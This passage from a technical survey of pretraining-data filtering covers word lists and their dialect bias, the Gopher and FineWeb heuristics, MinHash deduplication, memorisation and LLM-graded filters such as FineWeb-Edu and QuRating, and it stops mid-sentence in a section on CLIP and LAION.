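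Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by topic, and only 31% fell into groups that were mainly sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. The team also used a model to estimate which variety of American English each page was closest to. The list had removed 42% of the pages labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English. The labels are rough, since the model was trained on tweets and census data for the places they were posted from, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain a nearly sevenfold difference.

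### Gopher's rules

DeepMind's researchers knew of these problems when they built MassiveText, the training data for Gopher. In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), they explain that they avoided training a classifier on a "gold" set such as Wikipedia or Reddit-linked pages because it could favour one demographic group or erase some dialects from the data. They also decided against a word list, citing Dodge and colleagues, and instead removed explicit pages with Google's SafeSearch filter, which uses several signals.

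They considered ranking pages much as CCNet did, by the probability that an existing language model gives them, but decided against that too. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so it can get a high probability whatever its quality. Scoring a whole crawl with a language model also takes a lot of compute, and they thought it more likely to introduce bias.

For their web pages, which made up 48% of the training data, they wrote rules that ignore the subject and look only at the form of the text. A page had to pass all of these tests:

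- It has between 50 and 100,000 words, with an average word length of 3 to 10 characters.
- It has no more than one hash symbol, and no more than one ellipsis, for every ten words.
- No more than 90% of its lines start with a bullet point, and no more than 30% end with an ellipsis.
- At least 80% of its words contain a letter.
- It contains at least two of the words "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with".

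The last test catches lists of search keywords, which rarely contain such words. A second group of rules limits repetition. One drops a page if its most frequent pair of words makes up more than 20% of its characters. For example, "cheap flights" has 13 characters with the space, so 20 occurrences fill 26% of a 1,000-character page, and the rule drops the page. Other rules set similar limits on repeated lines, paragraphs and longer phrases.

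Anyone can read these rules and predict what they will do to a page, which is not true of a classifier with a weight for every word. But the rules are easy to satisfy, so a politely worded casino advertisement that a classifier would reject passes all of them.

### How MinHash finds near-copies

Builders who gave up classifiers relied more on deduplication. Exact copies are easy to find, but many web pages are copies with a name or date changed. Most builders look for these with MinHash, which estimates how similar two pages are.

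The Jaccard similarity of two pages is the share of their different pairs of neighbouring words that occur on both. If one page reads "the ferry from Dover to Calais leaves at noon" and another has "Dunkirk" in place of "Calais", each has eight pairs, and six of them, such as "ferry from", occur on both pages. There are ten different pairs in all, so the similarity is 6/10, or 0.6.

A hash function assigns every pair a fixed, effectively random number, and the program keeps only the lowest number for each page. Suppose the two lowest numbers are 9 for "to Dunkirk" and 17 for "ferry from". The Dunkirk page gets 9 and the Calais page gets 17, so they disagree. Under another hash function, the lowest number might belong to "at noon", which is on both pages, and they would agree. The pages agree whenever the lowest number belongs to one of the six pairs they share. Each of the ten pairs is equally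 likely to have the lowest number, so the probability that the pages agree is 0.6, the same as their similarity.

For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues represented each page by 112 numbers, computed by applying 112 hash functions to its five-word sequences. Comparing these numbers for every pair of pages would be impractical, since a billion pages make about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs. They divided the numbers into 14 bands of 8 and counted two pages as copies if they agreed on all 8 numbers in at least one band. A program can find such pages by sorting instead of comparing every pair.

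Two pages with similarity s agree on a whole band with probability s⁸. They fail to agree on any of the 14 bands with probability (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, so the program matches them with probability

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

At s = 0.75, the chance of matching on any one band is s⁸, or 0.10. The chance of failing on all 14 bands is 0.90¹⁴, or 0.23, so the chance of a match is 77%. For the ferry pages, where s = 0.6, the chance of a match is 21%.

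More hash functions make the boundary sharper. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) used 9,000 hash functions, in 450 bands of 20. The table compares the chance of a match under the two settings.

| Similarity of the two pages | FineWeb: 14 bands of 8 | Lee and colleagues: 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.60 | 21% | 1.6% |
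| 0.70 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 99.5% |

Both settings are meant to match pages that are at least 75% similar. FineWeb's misses more pages above that threshold and wrongly matches more below it, but Penedo and colleagues accepted these errors because their setting uses one-eightieth as many hashes. They then grouped the matches into clusters, so that two pages that both match a third count as copies of each other, and kept one random page from each cluster.

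### Copies and memorisation

Lee and colleagues studied how many duplicates remained in datasets that their makers had already deduplicated, and how those duplicates affected models. They found one 61-word passage about wedding decorations 61,036 times in C4. Using MinHash, they identified 3% of C4's pages as near-duplicates, compared with 14% in RealNews, a corpus of news articles where the same agency story appears on many sites.

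They also searched pages for passages repeated exactly elsewhere in the corpus. Their program sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. This puts repeated passages next to each other, so a single pass finds them all. Repeated passages of 50 tokens or more made up 7% of C4 and 19% of RealNews.

They then trained three models of 1.5 billion parameters, one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-copies of pages and one on C4 without repeated passages. Each model generated 100,000 texts with no prompt. After one pass through the data, 1.9% of the tokens from the first model belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied word for word from its training data. For the other two models, the figures were 0.19% and 0.14%.

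The smaller datasets did not make the models worse at predicting text. On C4 test pages without copies in the training data, the three models did about equally well. The model trained on the original C4 did better on test pages with copies, but only because it had been trained on those copies. This affects comparisons of models by loss, since 4.6% of C4's test pages had a near-copy in its training data. Lee and colleagues did not run downstream tests such as question answering, so their results are about memorisation and loss.

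*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) later tested the same three models and again found less memorisation after deduplication. It also suggested that no method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes will find every copy, partly because there is more than one reasonable definition of a copy. EleutherAI's *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) recommended deduplication for any model that people will use, even where it improves neither loss nor test scores, because it makes models leak less of their training data.

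### RefinedWeb

By 2023, the Chinchilla results had led developers to want much more text. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, a model the size of GPT-3 needs about 3.5 trillion tokens, ten times as many as the Pile or C4 contained. Collections of books and papers could not grow that much. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) asked whether web text would be enough without them. They were building the data for the Falcon models from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

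They avoided machine-learned filters except for language identification, to keep from adding bias. Their pipeline has these steps:

1. Drop pages from a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, and pages whose addresses contain suspicious words.
2. Extract the main text from the HTML and keep English pages. This leaves 48% of the documents.
3. Apply Gopher's rules, delete stray lines such as "3 likes", and drop any page that loses more than 5% of its text that way. This leaves 23%.
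4. Remove near-copies with Lee and colleagues' MinHash setting, cut out repeated passages of more than 50 tokens, and drop addresses that earlier parts of the corpus already contain. This leaves roughly a tenth.

The result was five trillion tokens, of which they published 600 billion. To test each stage, they trained a one-billion-parameter model on 27 billion tokens of its output and averaged the model's accuracy over six tasks, on which guessing would score about 38%. The model trained on the extracted text scored 52.7%, compared with 54.3% after the rules and 56.2% after deduplication, so deduplication added slightly more than the rules.

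They also applied their rules and deduplication to other people's corpora. OSCAR is another Common Crawl corpus, and its 2022 version came without deduplication. The table gives the change in average accuracy, in percentage points.

| Corpus | Rules only | Deduplication only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR, 2021 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| OSCAR, 2022 | −0.4 | +2.9 | +2.7 |
| C4 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
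| The Pile | +0.8 | +1.1 | +1.8 |

Deduplication helped every time, and it helped most on the corpora with the most copies to remove. The rules made one corpus worse, and for the Pile the team had to loosen them to keep them from deleting books and code. Many of these differences are under one point and come from a single comparison, so the fact that deduplication helped every time is better evidence than the size of any one gain. However, Penedo and colleagues mention a separate project, Pythia, whose models gained little on such tests from deduplicating the Pile.

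The paper is best known for the claim that web text alone is enough to train a good model. Models of 1 and 7 billion parameters trained only on RefinedWeb matched GPT-3 models trained with similar compute, and beat models trained on the Pile, even though the team had blocked Wikipedia, arXiv and other popular sources. This is strong evidence against the idea that a good model needs books and encyclopaedias in its training mix. But the tests covered only ordinary language, mostly sentence completion and question answering, and not programming, where the code in the Pile would have helped. According to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), however, the institute trained the full Falcon models on a mix of 3.5 trillion tokens, of which 84% was web text and 16% came from curated sources.

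### Developers who kept classifiers

Despite these doubts, many large developers still used learned filters. Google kept classifiers for GLaM and PaLM, and Meta used two learned filters for its first LLaMA models. According to *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's researchers ran five Common Crawl snapshots through CCNet's pipeline, which filtered out low-quality pages by perplexity. They then trained a linear classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites as references from random pages, and dropped everything that did not look like a reference. This filtered text made up 67% of the training mix. Another 15% was C4, which was filtered with hand-written rules. The researchers had found in early experiments that combining differently processed versions of Common Crawl improved performance. The full mix contained 1.4 trillion tokens, according to *Dolma* (2024).

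Pages cited by Wikipedia make a more varied reference set than Wikipedia itself, since they come from thousands of sites with different styles and layouts. Wikipedia editors judged them all worth citing, so the set resembles WebText, which relied on Reddit users to select pages.

Meta did not publish the classifier or its cut-off, so the makers of an open copy had to guess. *RedPajama* (2024) describes how they extracted 38 million links from Wikipedia, downloaded 300,000 of the pages and trained a fastText classifier that uses single words as features. As with the Pile, corpus size determined the cut-off, and they dropped pages that scored below 0.25 to bring their corpus to about the size of Meta's.

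*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compared models trained on differently filtered versions of the same data and found that quality filtering improved them even though it left less text to train on. This fits Gao's curve, which rose before it fell. Filtering out toxic text made models less likely to produce toxic language but also worse at recognising it. Fine-tuning reduced the effects of these choices but did not remove them.

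### FineWeb

Open corpora had meanwhile reached the scale of the largest private ones. Dolma, from the Allen Institute for AI, contains three trillion tokens from several kinds of source. It cleans its web portion with rules from Gopher and C4 and uses classifiers there only for language and toxicity. RedPajama v2 covers 84 Common Crawl snapshots, about 20 trillion tokens after deduplication. Following CCNet's approach, it attaches more than 40 quality measurements to the pages and leaves filtering to users.

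Most of these rules came from someone reading samples and deciding what looked bad. Hugging Face's FineWeb, from 2024, was the most thorough attempt to test them. For each choice in the pipeline, Penedo and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their data, and compared their average scores on eight benchmarks. They trained two models on each version, with different random samples and starting values, to reduce the effect of chance. They used 28 billion tokens per model to test rules and 350 billion for some tests of deduplication. They trained over 70 models, which took 80,000 hours on H100 processors.

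Deduplication gave the most surprising result. The team first deduplicated all 96 snapshots together, working from newest to oldest and dropping any text that a newer snapshot already contained. This removed up to 90% of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens. A model trained on a sample of these tokens was hardly better than one trained on text with no deduplication, and far worse than one trained on RefinedWeb.

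To find out why, they trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that had survived from the late 2013 snapshot and another on text the process had removed from it, after deduplicating that text on its own. The second model was better. When they read samples, they found more advertisements, incoherent keyword lists and badly formatted text in the part they had kept.

A likely reason is that good pages stay online for years. Suppose a useful article appears in 40 snapshots and a spam page in only one. If each snapshot is deduplicated separately, the corpus keeps 40 copies of the article and one of the spam page. Deduplicating all the snapshots together leaves one copy of each, so the spam page counts as much as the article. The effect is strongest in the oldest snapshots, because their good pages also appear in newer ones and are removed as duplicates, leaving only the short-lived pages.

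Penedo and colleagues therefore settled on deduplicating each snapshot separately, which matched RefinedWeb's performance. They suspected that most of the benefit comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm. They also tried milder ways to deduplicate across snapshots, such as keeping one page per web address, but all of them produced worse models.

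These tests may understate the harm from repetition. Penedo and colleagues considered an extreme case of 100 identical snapshots of 200 billion tokens each. A random sample of 350 billion tokens would contain each page fewer than two times on average, while the full 20 trillion would contain it 100 times. What works for a 350-billion-token run may therefore not work for a run forty times longer.

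The team then turned to rules. The closing-punctuation rule, the most helpful single rule from C4, removed about 30% of the text. The other C4 rules together gave a larger gain and removed only about 7%, so the team adopted those.

For new rules, they needed samples of good and bad text, and the failed deduplication had supplied both. The 2013 snapshot deduplicated on its own served as the good sample, and what the global process had left of it served as the bad one. They calculated more than 50 statistics for each page, such as average line length, and looked for ranges of values that were commoner in the bad sample. For example, pages on which fewer than 12% of lines end in punctuation were much more common there. This gave 16 candidate rules. The team trained models to test each one on a different snapshot, and kept three:

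- Drop a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation. This removes 10% of the text.
- Drop a page if repeated lines hold too many of its characters. This removes 12%. The paper gives the limit as 10% in the main text and 1% in an appendix.
- Drop a page if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. This removes about 4%.

Together, the rules removed 22% of the text and raised the average score by about 1%, a small gain for so much work. The 16 candidates all scored between 42.0% and 42.9%, so some of the top rules may have ranked high by luck. But the combined rules held up in a separate check and raised FineWeb's score above C4's while removing less text.

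FineWeb's procedure for choosing rules also resembles training a classifier. It starts with a good sample and a bad one and finds the features that separate them, as GPT-3's filter did. But FineWeb's rules measure a page's layout, while a classifier like GPT-3's counts its words. Because a rule about line endings ignores topic, it doesn't select pages about politics over pages about food, and it can't distinguish a chemistry lecture from a casino advertisement.

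Each stage of FineWeb's pipeline improved the benchmark average, but the same team got a larger gain by running a learned classifier over the result to make FineWeb-Edu. For DCLM, Li and colleagues reproduced RefinedWeb's rule-based pipeline and trained a fastText classifier with a random sample of its output as the negative examples. This classifier did better than the other learned filters they tried. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) also applies rules before fastText, for an Arabic corpus. When rules have already removed spam and menus from the negative examples, the classifier has to learn to separate good pages from acceptable ones.

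## 2023–2024: language models as graders of web pages

From 2023, researchers tried filtering web pages more directly, by describing a good page in ordinary language and prompting a large language model to rate pages against that description. Hand-written rules cannot separate a chemistry lecture from a casino advertisement, and a classifier trained on a reference set learns only how much a page resembles its examples. Filtering with a prompted model requires no collection of trusted text, and developers can change the standard by rewriting the prompt.

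Grading trillions of tokens with a large model takes too much compute, so most projects grade only a sample, often a few hundred thousand pages. They then train a small classifier to predict the large model's ratings and run it over the whole pool. This approach assumes that highly rated pages make good training text and that the classifier reproduces the ratings well enough.

### phi-1: code for students

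Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied the method to program code in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, while building phi-1, a small code-writing model from Microsoft Research. They read random samples of public code and found much of it useless to a learner. Some files only defined constants or configured windows, some depended on other files, and many algorithms were inside long, badly documented functions.

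"Textbooks Are All You Need" (2023) filtered a pool of 35 million Python files and Stack Overflow posts, about 35 billion tokens. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 of these samples for their "educational value for a student whose goal is to learn basic coding concepts". An existing code model then turned each rated sample into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, learned to predict GPT-4's rating from the embedding. The filter kept about 6 billion tokens, or 17%.

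To test the filter, they trained models of 350 million parameters and measured them on HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes short Python functions from descriptions. The model trained on unfiltered code stopped improving at 12.19%, even after 200 billion tokens of training. The model trained on filtered code reached 17.68% after about 75 billion tokens, or about twelve passes through the 6 billion filtered tokens.

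That is a large gain for less than half the compute. But HumanEval consists of short, self-contained exercises, much like the code the prompt was written to select, so the result is weak evidence of how well the filter works for larger programs. The filter also accounts for only part of phi-1's success. Adding textbooks written by GPT-3.5 raised the small model to 20.12%, and the full phi-1, with 1.3 billion parameters, reached 50.6% only after further training on generated exercises.

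### QuRating: comparing pages in pairs

In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) compared educational value with three other standards: writing style, the number of facts and trivia, and the expertise a reader needs.

QuRating had GPT-3.5 compare texts in pairs rather than score each one, because the model was better at comparing two texts than at judging one. In a small trial, the researchers ranked ten documents by writing style and had GPT-3.5 do the same. Its ranking had a rank correlation with theirs of 0.79 when it compared the documents in pairs and 0.61 when it scored each one separately (1 means the same order).

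A filter needs one number per page, so the team converted the comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rate competitors from the results of their matches. It assumes that

chance that the grader picks B over A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_B − s_A))),

where s_A and s_B are the scores of the two pages. If B's score is 2 higher than A's, the grader picks B 88% of the time. If C's score is 2 higher than B's, the model predicts that C will beat A 98% of the time, although nobody has compared them.

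GPT-3.5 judged 250,000 pairs of texts on each criterion, in both orders, because language models tend to favour a text for its position in the prompt. The team then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to output scores that fit these judgements. This model matched GPT-3.5's judgements on over 93% of held-out pairs, and it scored a corpus of 260 billion tokens.

They trained a new 1.3-billion-parameter model on each selection of 30 billion tokens from that corpus. They drew pages at random with probability proportional to e^(s/τ), where s is the page's score. The scores have a standard deviation of 1, so with τ = 2 a page two standard deviations above the average is e¹, or 2.7, times as likely to be drawn as an average page. Setting τ to zero keeps only the top pages, and a very large τ makes the choice almost uniformly random. The table gives each model's perplexity on held-out text (lower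 is better) and its average accuracy on ten tasks.

| Selection | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.96 | 44.9 |
| Most like Wikipedia | 10.67 | 42.9 |
| Lowest perplexity under an existing model | 11.92 | 41.7 |
| Writing style, τ = 2 | 8.90 | 45.0 |
| Required expertise, τ = 2 | 8.93 | 46.0 |
| Facts and trivia, τ = 2 | 8.91 | 46.2 |
| Educational value, τ = 2 | 8.91 | 46.7 |
| Educational value, top pages only | 10.59 | 46.7 |
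| Random, 45 billion tokens | 8.46 | 46.8 |

Selecting pages by educational value worked best. With τ = 2, it beat random selection on all ten tasks and nearly matched a model trained on 50% more random text. Keeping only the top pages gave the same average, with larger gains on reading comprehension but small losses elsewhere. Selecting by writing style barely helped, although it gave the lowest perplexity of the 30-billion-token selections.

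The older methods did worse than random selection. One likely reason is that the corpus came from RedPajama, whose creators had already filtered its web pages for similarity to pages cited by Wikipedia, so a second filter of that kind mainly reduced the variety of the data.

Small differences in the table may be noise. In a separate test, the team took one random selection and changed only the order of the texts during training. Ordering them from easy to hard raised accuracy by 0.6 points, and ordering them from hard to easy raised it by 0.5.

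The scores are also skewed in odd ways. Some pages that scored high for educational value were about schools and universities but taught nothing. When Wettig and colleagues used the educational score to select 10% of a set of websites' "about" pages, they kept 16% of the pages on research and universities and 6% of those on women's fashion.

Scoring the corpus took 520 hours on an H100 processor, and each training run took about 200. The filter saved the equivalent of 100 hours, so at this scale filtering used more compute than it saved. It would save compute overall only for a larger model or a corpus that many people reuse.

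### Ask-LLM: the probability of "yes"

Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, had the grader read every page instead of using a small classifier. Their method, Ask-LLM, puts the page in a prompt and asks for a yes or no answer on whether it contains "informative signal for pre-training a large-language model". The prompt adds that an informative text should be well formatted, contain usable knowledge of the world and have no harmful content. The page's score is the probability the grader assigns to "yes" as its next token, which gives a fine-grained ranking without generating any text.

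The graders were Flan-T5 models, which Google had trained to follow instructions. The team selected between 10% and 80% of C4's 184 billion tokens and trained T5 models of 60 million and 800 million parameters on the selections. Every run processed 524 billion tokens, so a model trained on a 20% selection went through it about 14 times.

"How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs" summarised results on 111 tasks as one number, the percentage of the performance gap between a model and the next larger one that a data selection closes. For the larger of the two models trained, the 20% of C4 that Ask-LLM rated best closed 33% of the gap. A random 20% widened it by 6.5%, and a selection by perplexity widened it by 32.7%. For the smaller model, Ask-LLM closed only 4.2% of the gap.

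The scores behind that 33% are less striking. Accuracy rose from 86.7 to 87.3 on SQuAD, from 82.5 to 83.0 on SuperGLUE, and from 40.7 to 43.6 on MMLU, where training on a random 20% of C4 gave 43.3. Scores rose four points on a group of question-answering tasks and fell more than one point on a group of reasoning tasks. Ask-LLM was clearly better than perplexity filtering, but its advantage over unfiltered C4 was small on most tests. In Li and colleagues' later comparison of model-based filters, a simple fastText classifier performed best.

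Ask-LLM and perplexity produced almost unrelated rankings of pages. Perplexity gave good scores to texts that repeat a phrase endlessly and a poor score to a detailed page about an art installation in Manchester, because the page's words rarely occur together. Ask-LLM made neither error. Sachdeva and colleagues argued that the compute it requires is justified because developers can spread it over many training runs on the same corpus.

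### Llama 2 as a grader for Llama 3

Meta used the two-step method for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two kinds of quality filter. One is a fastText classifier that recognises text Wikipedia might cite, like the one used for the first LLaMA. For the other, Meta's researchers wrote down their quality requirements, had the chat version of Llama 2 decide whether sample pages met them, and trained DistilRoberta, a small text classifier, on the answers.

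They trained separate DistilRoberta classifiers for code and reasoning, again on labels from Llama 2. They tuned Llama 2's prompts to find mathematical deduction, scientific reasoning, and code mixed with ordinary prose. A classifier based on Llama 2 ranked pages in other languages. Another classifier sorted pages by subject so that the team could reduce topics that are too common on the web, such as arts and entertainment.

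About 50% of the tokens in the final mix were general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. Meta credited Llama 3's gains mainly to better and more varied data and to longer training. But it did not publish cut-offs, retention rates or results for the separate filters, so outsiders cannot tell how much the Llama 2 labels contributed.

### FineWeb-Edu

Penedo and colleagues set out to test the method in the open. They had Llama 3 70B, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, grade 460,000 pages from one FineWeb snapshot for their value in teaching children up to "grade school" level. The prompt has the grader build up the mark one point at a time:

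- One point if the page has some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements.
- Another if it deals with matters relevant to education but is superficial, disorganised or mixed with other material.
- A third if it is coherent, suits educational use and introduces key concepts from school curricula.
- A fourth if it is highly useful for teaching at no higher than grade-school level and clearly written, like a textbook chapter.
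- A fifth if it is outstanding, with detailed reasoning that is easy to follow and nothing complex or off the subject.

The grader then justifies the total in up to 100 words and states the mark. The team found that this worked better than asking for a single rating. They chose the school level because the grader otherwise favoured highly technical pages, such as abstracts of scientific papers. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* report says they also tried two Mixtral models as graders, and a jury of those two and Llama 3, but Llama 3 alone was the most reliable.

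The small classifier has two parts. An existing embedding model, Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, turns a page into a list of numbers e₁, e₂ and so on. A linear formula then computes the mark:

mark = b + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

This is the same weighted sum as in GPT-3's filter, but it uses an embedding instead of word counts and predicts a grade instead of membership in a reference set. The team learned b and the weights from 410,000 of the graded pages and left the embedding model unchanged. The classifier rounds its result to a whole number from 0 to 5, and FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that get at least 3, which means an unrounded score of at least 2.5. A single test sentence on the model card, Hugging Face's *fineweb edu classifier*, scores 0.08.

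On the 50,000 graded pages held back for testing, the classifier had an F1 score of 82% at this cut-off. F1 combines precision (the share of kept pages that Llama 3 also scored at least 3) and recall (the share of pages Llama 3 scored at least 3 that the classifier keeps). If both were 82%, Llama 3 would have scored about one in six kept pages below 3.

The cut-off of 3 left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. A cut-off of 2 left 5.4 trillion, which Hugging Face released separately. In short training runs, stricter cut-offs kept raising scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning but sharply lowered scores on HellaSwag and PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects. The team chose 3 as the best compromise.

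A model of 1.7 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC, compared with 33% and 46% for a model of the same size trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb. Guessing would give 25% on MMLU, so the margin over guessing grew from 8 to 12 points. The FineWeb-Edu model scored slightly lower on HellaSwag. It reached 33.6% on MMLU after only 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on the next best open corpus needed about 300 billion.

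The four-point difference on MMLU is much larger than the effect of any of FineWeb's hand-written rules. However, MMLU and ARC consist of exam questions, and the filter selects pages that would suit a classroom. Penedo and colleagues also measured how well the two models predicted other kinds of text. The table gives perplexities, so lower is better.

| Test text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
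|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers (arXiv) | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia on mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Program code (GitHub) | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Books | 22.1 | 24.0 |
| C4 | 12.7 | 15.6 |
| Wikipedia on arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets, White-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets, African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 |

Filtering for "higher quality" made the model better at school subjects such as science, but worse at conversation, entertainment and informal English. The decline was greatest on tweets in African American English, the variety that C4's word list had also affected most. The team did not remove test texts from the training data, so some of the lower figures may reflect memorised pages.

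The method spread quickly. NVIDIA's *classifiers.fineweb edu* documentation describes a similar classifier trained on the same pages with scores from Mixtral 8x22B. *propella-1* (2026) calls the method the dominant form of model-based filtering since 2024 but criticizes it for merging several kinds of quality into a single score. It instead introduces a family of small language models that label each page with 18 separate properties, which users can combine as they wish. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) addresses another concern, that a classifier may respond to encyclopaedic style instead of content.

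### What it costs to grade a trillion tokens

FineWeb-Edu's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the small classifier saves. Assume that a page has 700 tokens, so that a trillion tokens is 1.43 billion pages. Assume also that the grading prompt adds 450 tokens and the written justification 150. The grader then processes 1,300 tokens per page, or 1.86 trillion in all. Computing a prediction takes 2 operations per parameter and token, so with 70 billion parameters the total is

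2 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.86 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.6 × 10²³ operations.

At the largest scale of Li and colleagues' benchmark, an H100 performed about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and at that speed grading takes about 170,000 H100-hours. This estimate is probably too low, since a model writes text less efficiently than it trains. The classifiers' times were measured and then scaled to a trillion tokens. The dollar figures assume $2.50 per H100-hour.

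| Method | H100-hours per trillion tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B with the FineWeb-Edu prompt | 170,000 | $425,000 |
| QuRating's 1.3-billion-parameter model | 2,000 | $5,000 |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier | 400 | $1,000 |

By the same estimate, grading the 460,000 sample pages took only about 55 hours, so the labels add almost nothing to the bill.

Grading through a commercial service would cost a similar order of magnitude. At an assumed $0.30 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written, grading a trillion tokens would cost about $1 million. *LittleLearner* (2026), a project to build a corpus limited to primary-school knowledge, estimates that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu with Google's Gemini Flash would cost $46 million, or about $35 million per trillion tokens. The two estimates would match if the grader wrote about 10,000 tokens of reasoning for each page, so the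 length of the grader's output can affect the cost more than the length of the page.

Whether direct grading is practical depends on the size of the model trained on the filtered data. Li and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter run needs 276 billion tokens and takes 7,300 H100-hours. A filter that keeps 9% of its pool has to score about 3.1 trillion tokens to supply that run. Scoring them with FineWeb-Edu's classifier would add about 1,200 H100-hours, while Llama 3 70B would need about 70 times as many H100-hours as the training. But the largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and grading a pool of 15 trillion tokens directly would have added only about a tenth to that.

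### Grading clusters and lines

*TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) grades a larger, more carefully chosen sample of pages without grading every page. It groups pages by embedding into a tree, with broad clusters at the top and narrower ones below. Gemini 2.5 Flash grades 100 random pages from a cluster on a scale of 0 to 5. With the team's general-purpose prompt, the program keeps the whole cluster if the average is at least 3, discards it if the average is 1 or less, and otherwise splits it into smaller clusters, which it tests in the same way. This concentrates the grading on mixed clusters, where a single decision for the whole cluster would be wrong most often.

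The method graded less than 10% of the text, but a tenth of the 5.85 billion pages in the team's version of FineWeb would still be over a thousand times the sample graded for FineWeb-Edu.

The team trained Google's small open Gemma 3 models from scratch on 172 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. They used two prompts, FineWeb-Edu's and the general one, which rewards clear language and any kind of knowledge, from children's stories to technical manuals. The table gives the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter models trained on FineWeb text. WinoGrande is a set of pronoun puzzles.

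| Training text | HellaSwag | ARC | PIQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quality filter | 71.1 | 37.9 | 78.4 | 63.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier | 68.6 | 48.5 | 78.2 | 60.6 |
| Clusters, FineWeb-Edu prompt | 70.7 | 47.3 | 79.6 | 62.3 |
| Clusters, general prompt | 72.5 | 45.5 | 79.7 | 63.5 |

FineWeb-Edu's classifier again raised ARC and lowered HellaSwag, this time by 2.5 points. The general prompt raised ARC by less but improved all four tests over unfiltered text. The two cluster rows share a grader and a method, so the difference between them comes from the prompt. Busa-Fekete and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the classifier is less controlled, because the classifier was trained on Llama 3's scores, not Gemini's. On MMLU, which the table omits, these models scored between 25% and 28%, close to guessing. The team also reported gains on C4, but C4 has only 173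 billion tokens, so a selection of 172 billion leaves out almost nothing.

All of these filters keep or drop whole pages. Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) graded single lines in *FinerWeb-10BT*. They had GPT-4o mini either mark each of the 328,472 lines in 20,000 FineWeb pages as clean or describe its fault in free text. They then merged the 547 resulting descriptions into eight groups, such as formatting errors, bibliographic references and spam. About 14% of the lines had some fault, even after FineWeb's own rule-based filtering. Two people who checked 726 of the lines mostly agreed with the labels, but the model was oversensitive to rude language in places and sometimes marked "shut up" as toxic.

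The researchers trained a classifier on these labels and ran it over 10 billion tokens. A list of photo tags and a patent number scored near 0, and ordinary sentences scored near 1. One cut-off removed 8% of the text and a stricter one removed 25%. They then trained five 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models on each version of the text. The models trained on cleaned text did slightly better on HellaSwag, at about 31%, and matched the best score of the models trained on uncleaned text in 32% fewer training steps.

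The result held over repeated runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but guessing scores 25% on HellaSwag, so these models had learned little of what the test measures. Henriksson and colleagues did not compare their filter with random removal of the same amount of text. Nor did they compare it with C4's rule on closing punctuation, which also works line by line and had raised scores on the same test for Penedo and colleagues.

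## 2023–2024: filters compared by training the same model on each dataset

The tests of these graders are hard to compare because the groups trained different models for different lengths of time on text from different pools. Each group showed that its filter beat some baseline, but a developer cannot use these results to choose between the filters.

Finished models are even harder to compare. GPT-3 and LLaMA were trained on different web text, but they also differ in size and length of training, so the gap between their scores is weak evidence of which text is better.

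A fixed-recipe test removes these differences by training the same model on every dataset, with the same code and number of tokens, and giving the finished models the same benchmarks. Any difference in their scores then comes from the data or from chance. Google's researchers worked this way on C4 in 2019, and so did Penedo and colleagues on RefinedWeb and FineWeb, but each group used its own recipe and candidate datasets. The first large contest with a shared data pool and a public recipe was for images.

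### Images and captions

CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, matches images with text. One network turns an image into a list of numbers and another does the same for a caption. Training makes the two lists similar when the caption belongs to the image and different when it doesn't. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs, which it did not release.

The group LAION built public replacements from Common Crawl, where many images come with a short description in the page's code. Many of these descriptions are useless, such as a file name or a slogan. LAION therefore used OpenAI's finished model as a filter. It computed the cosine similarity of each image's numbers a and its caption's numbers b,

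cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

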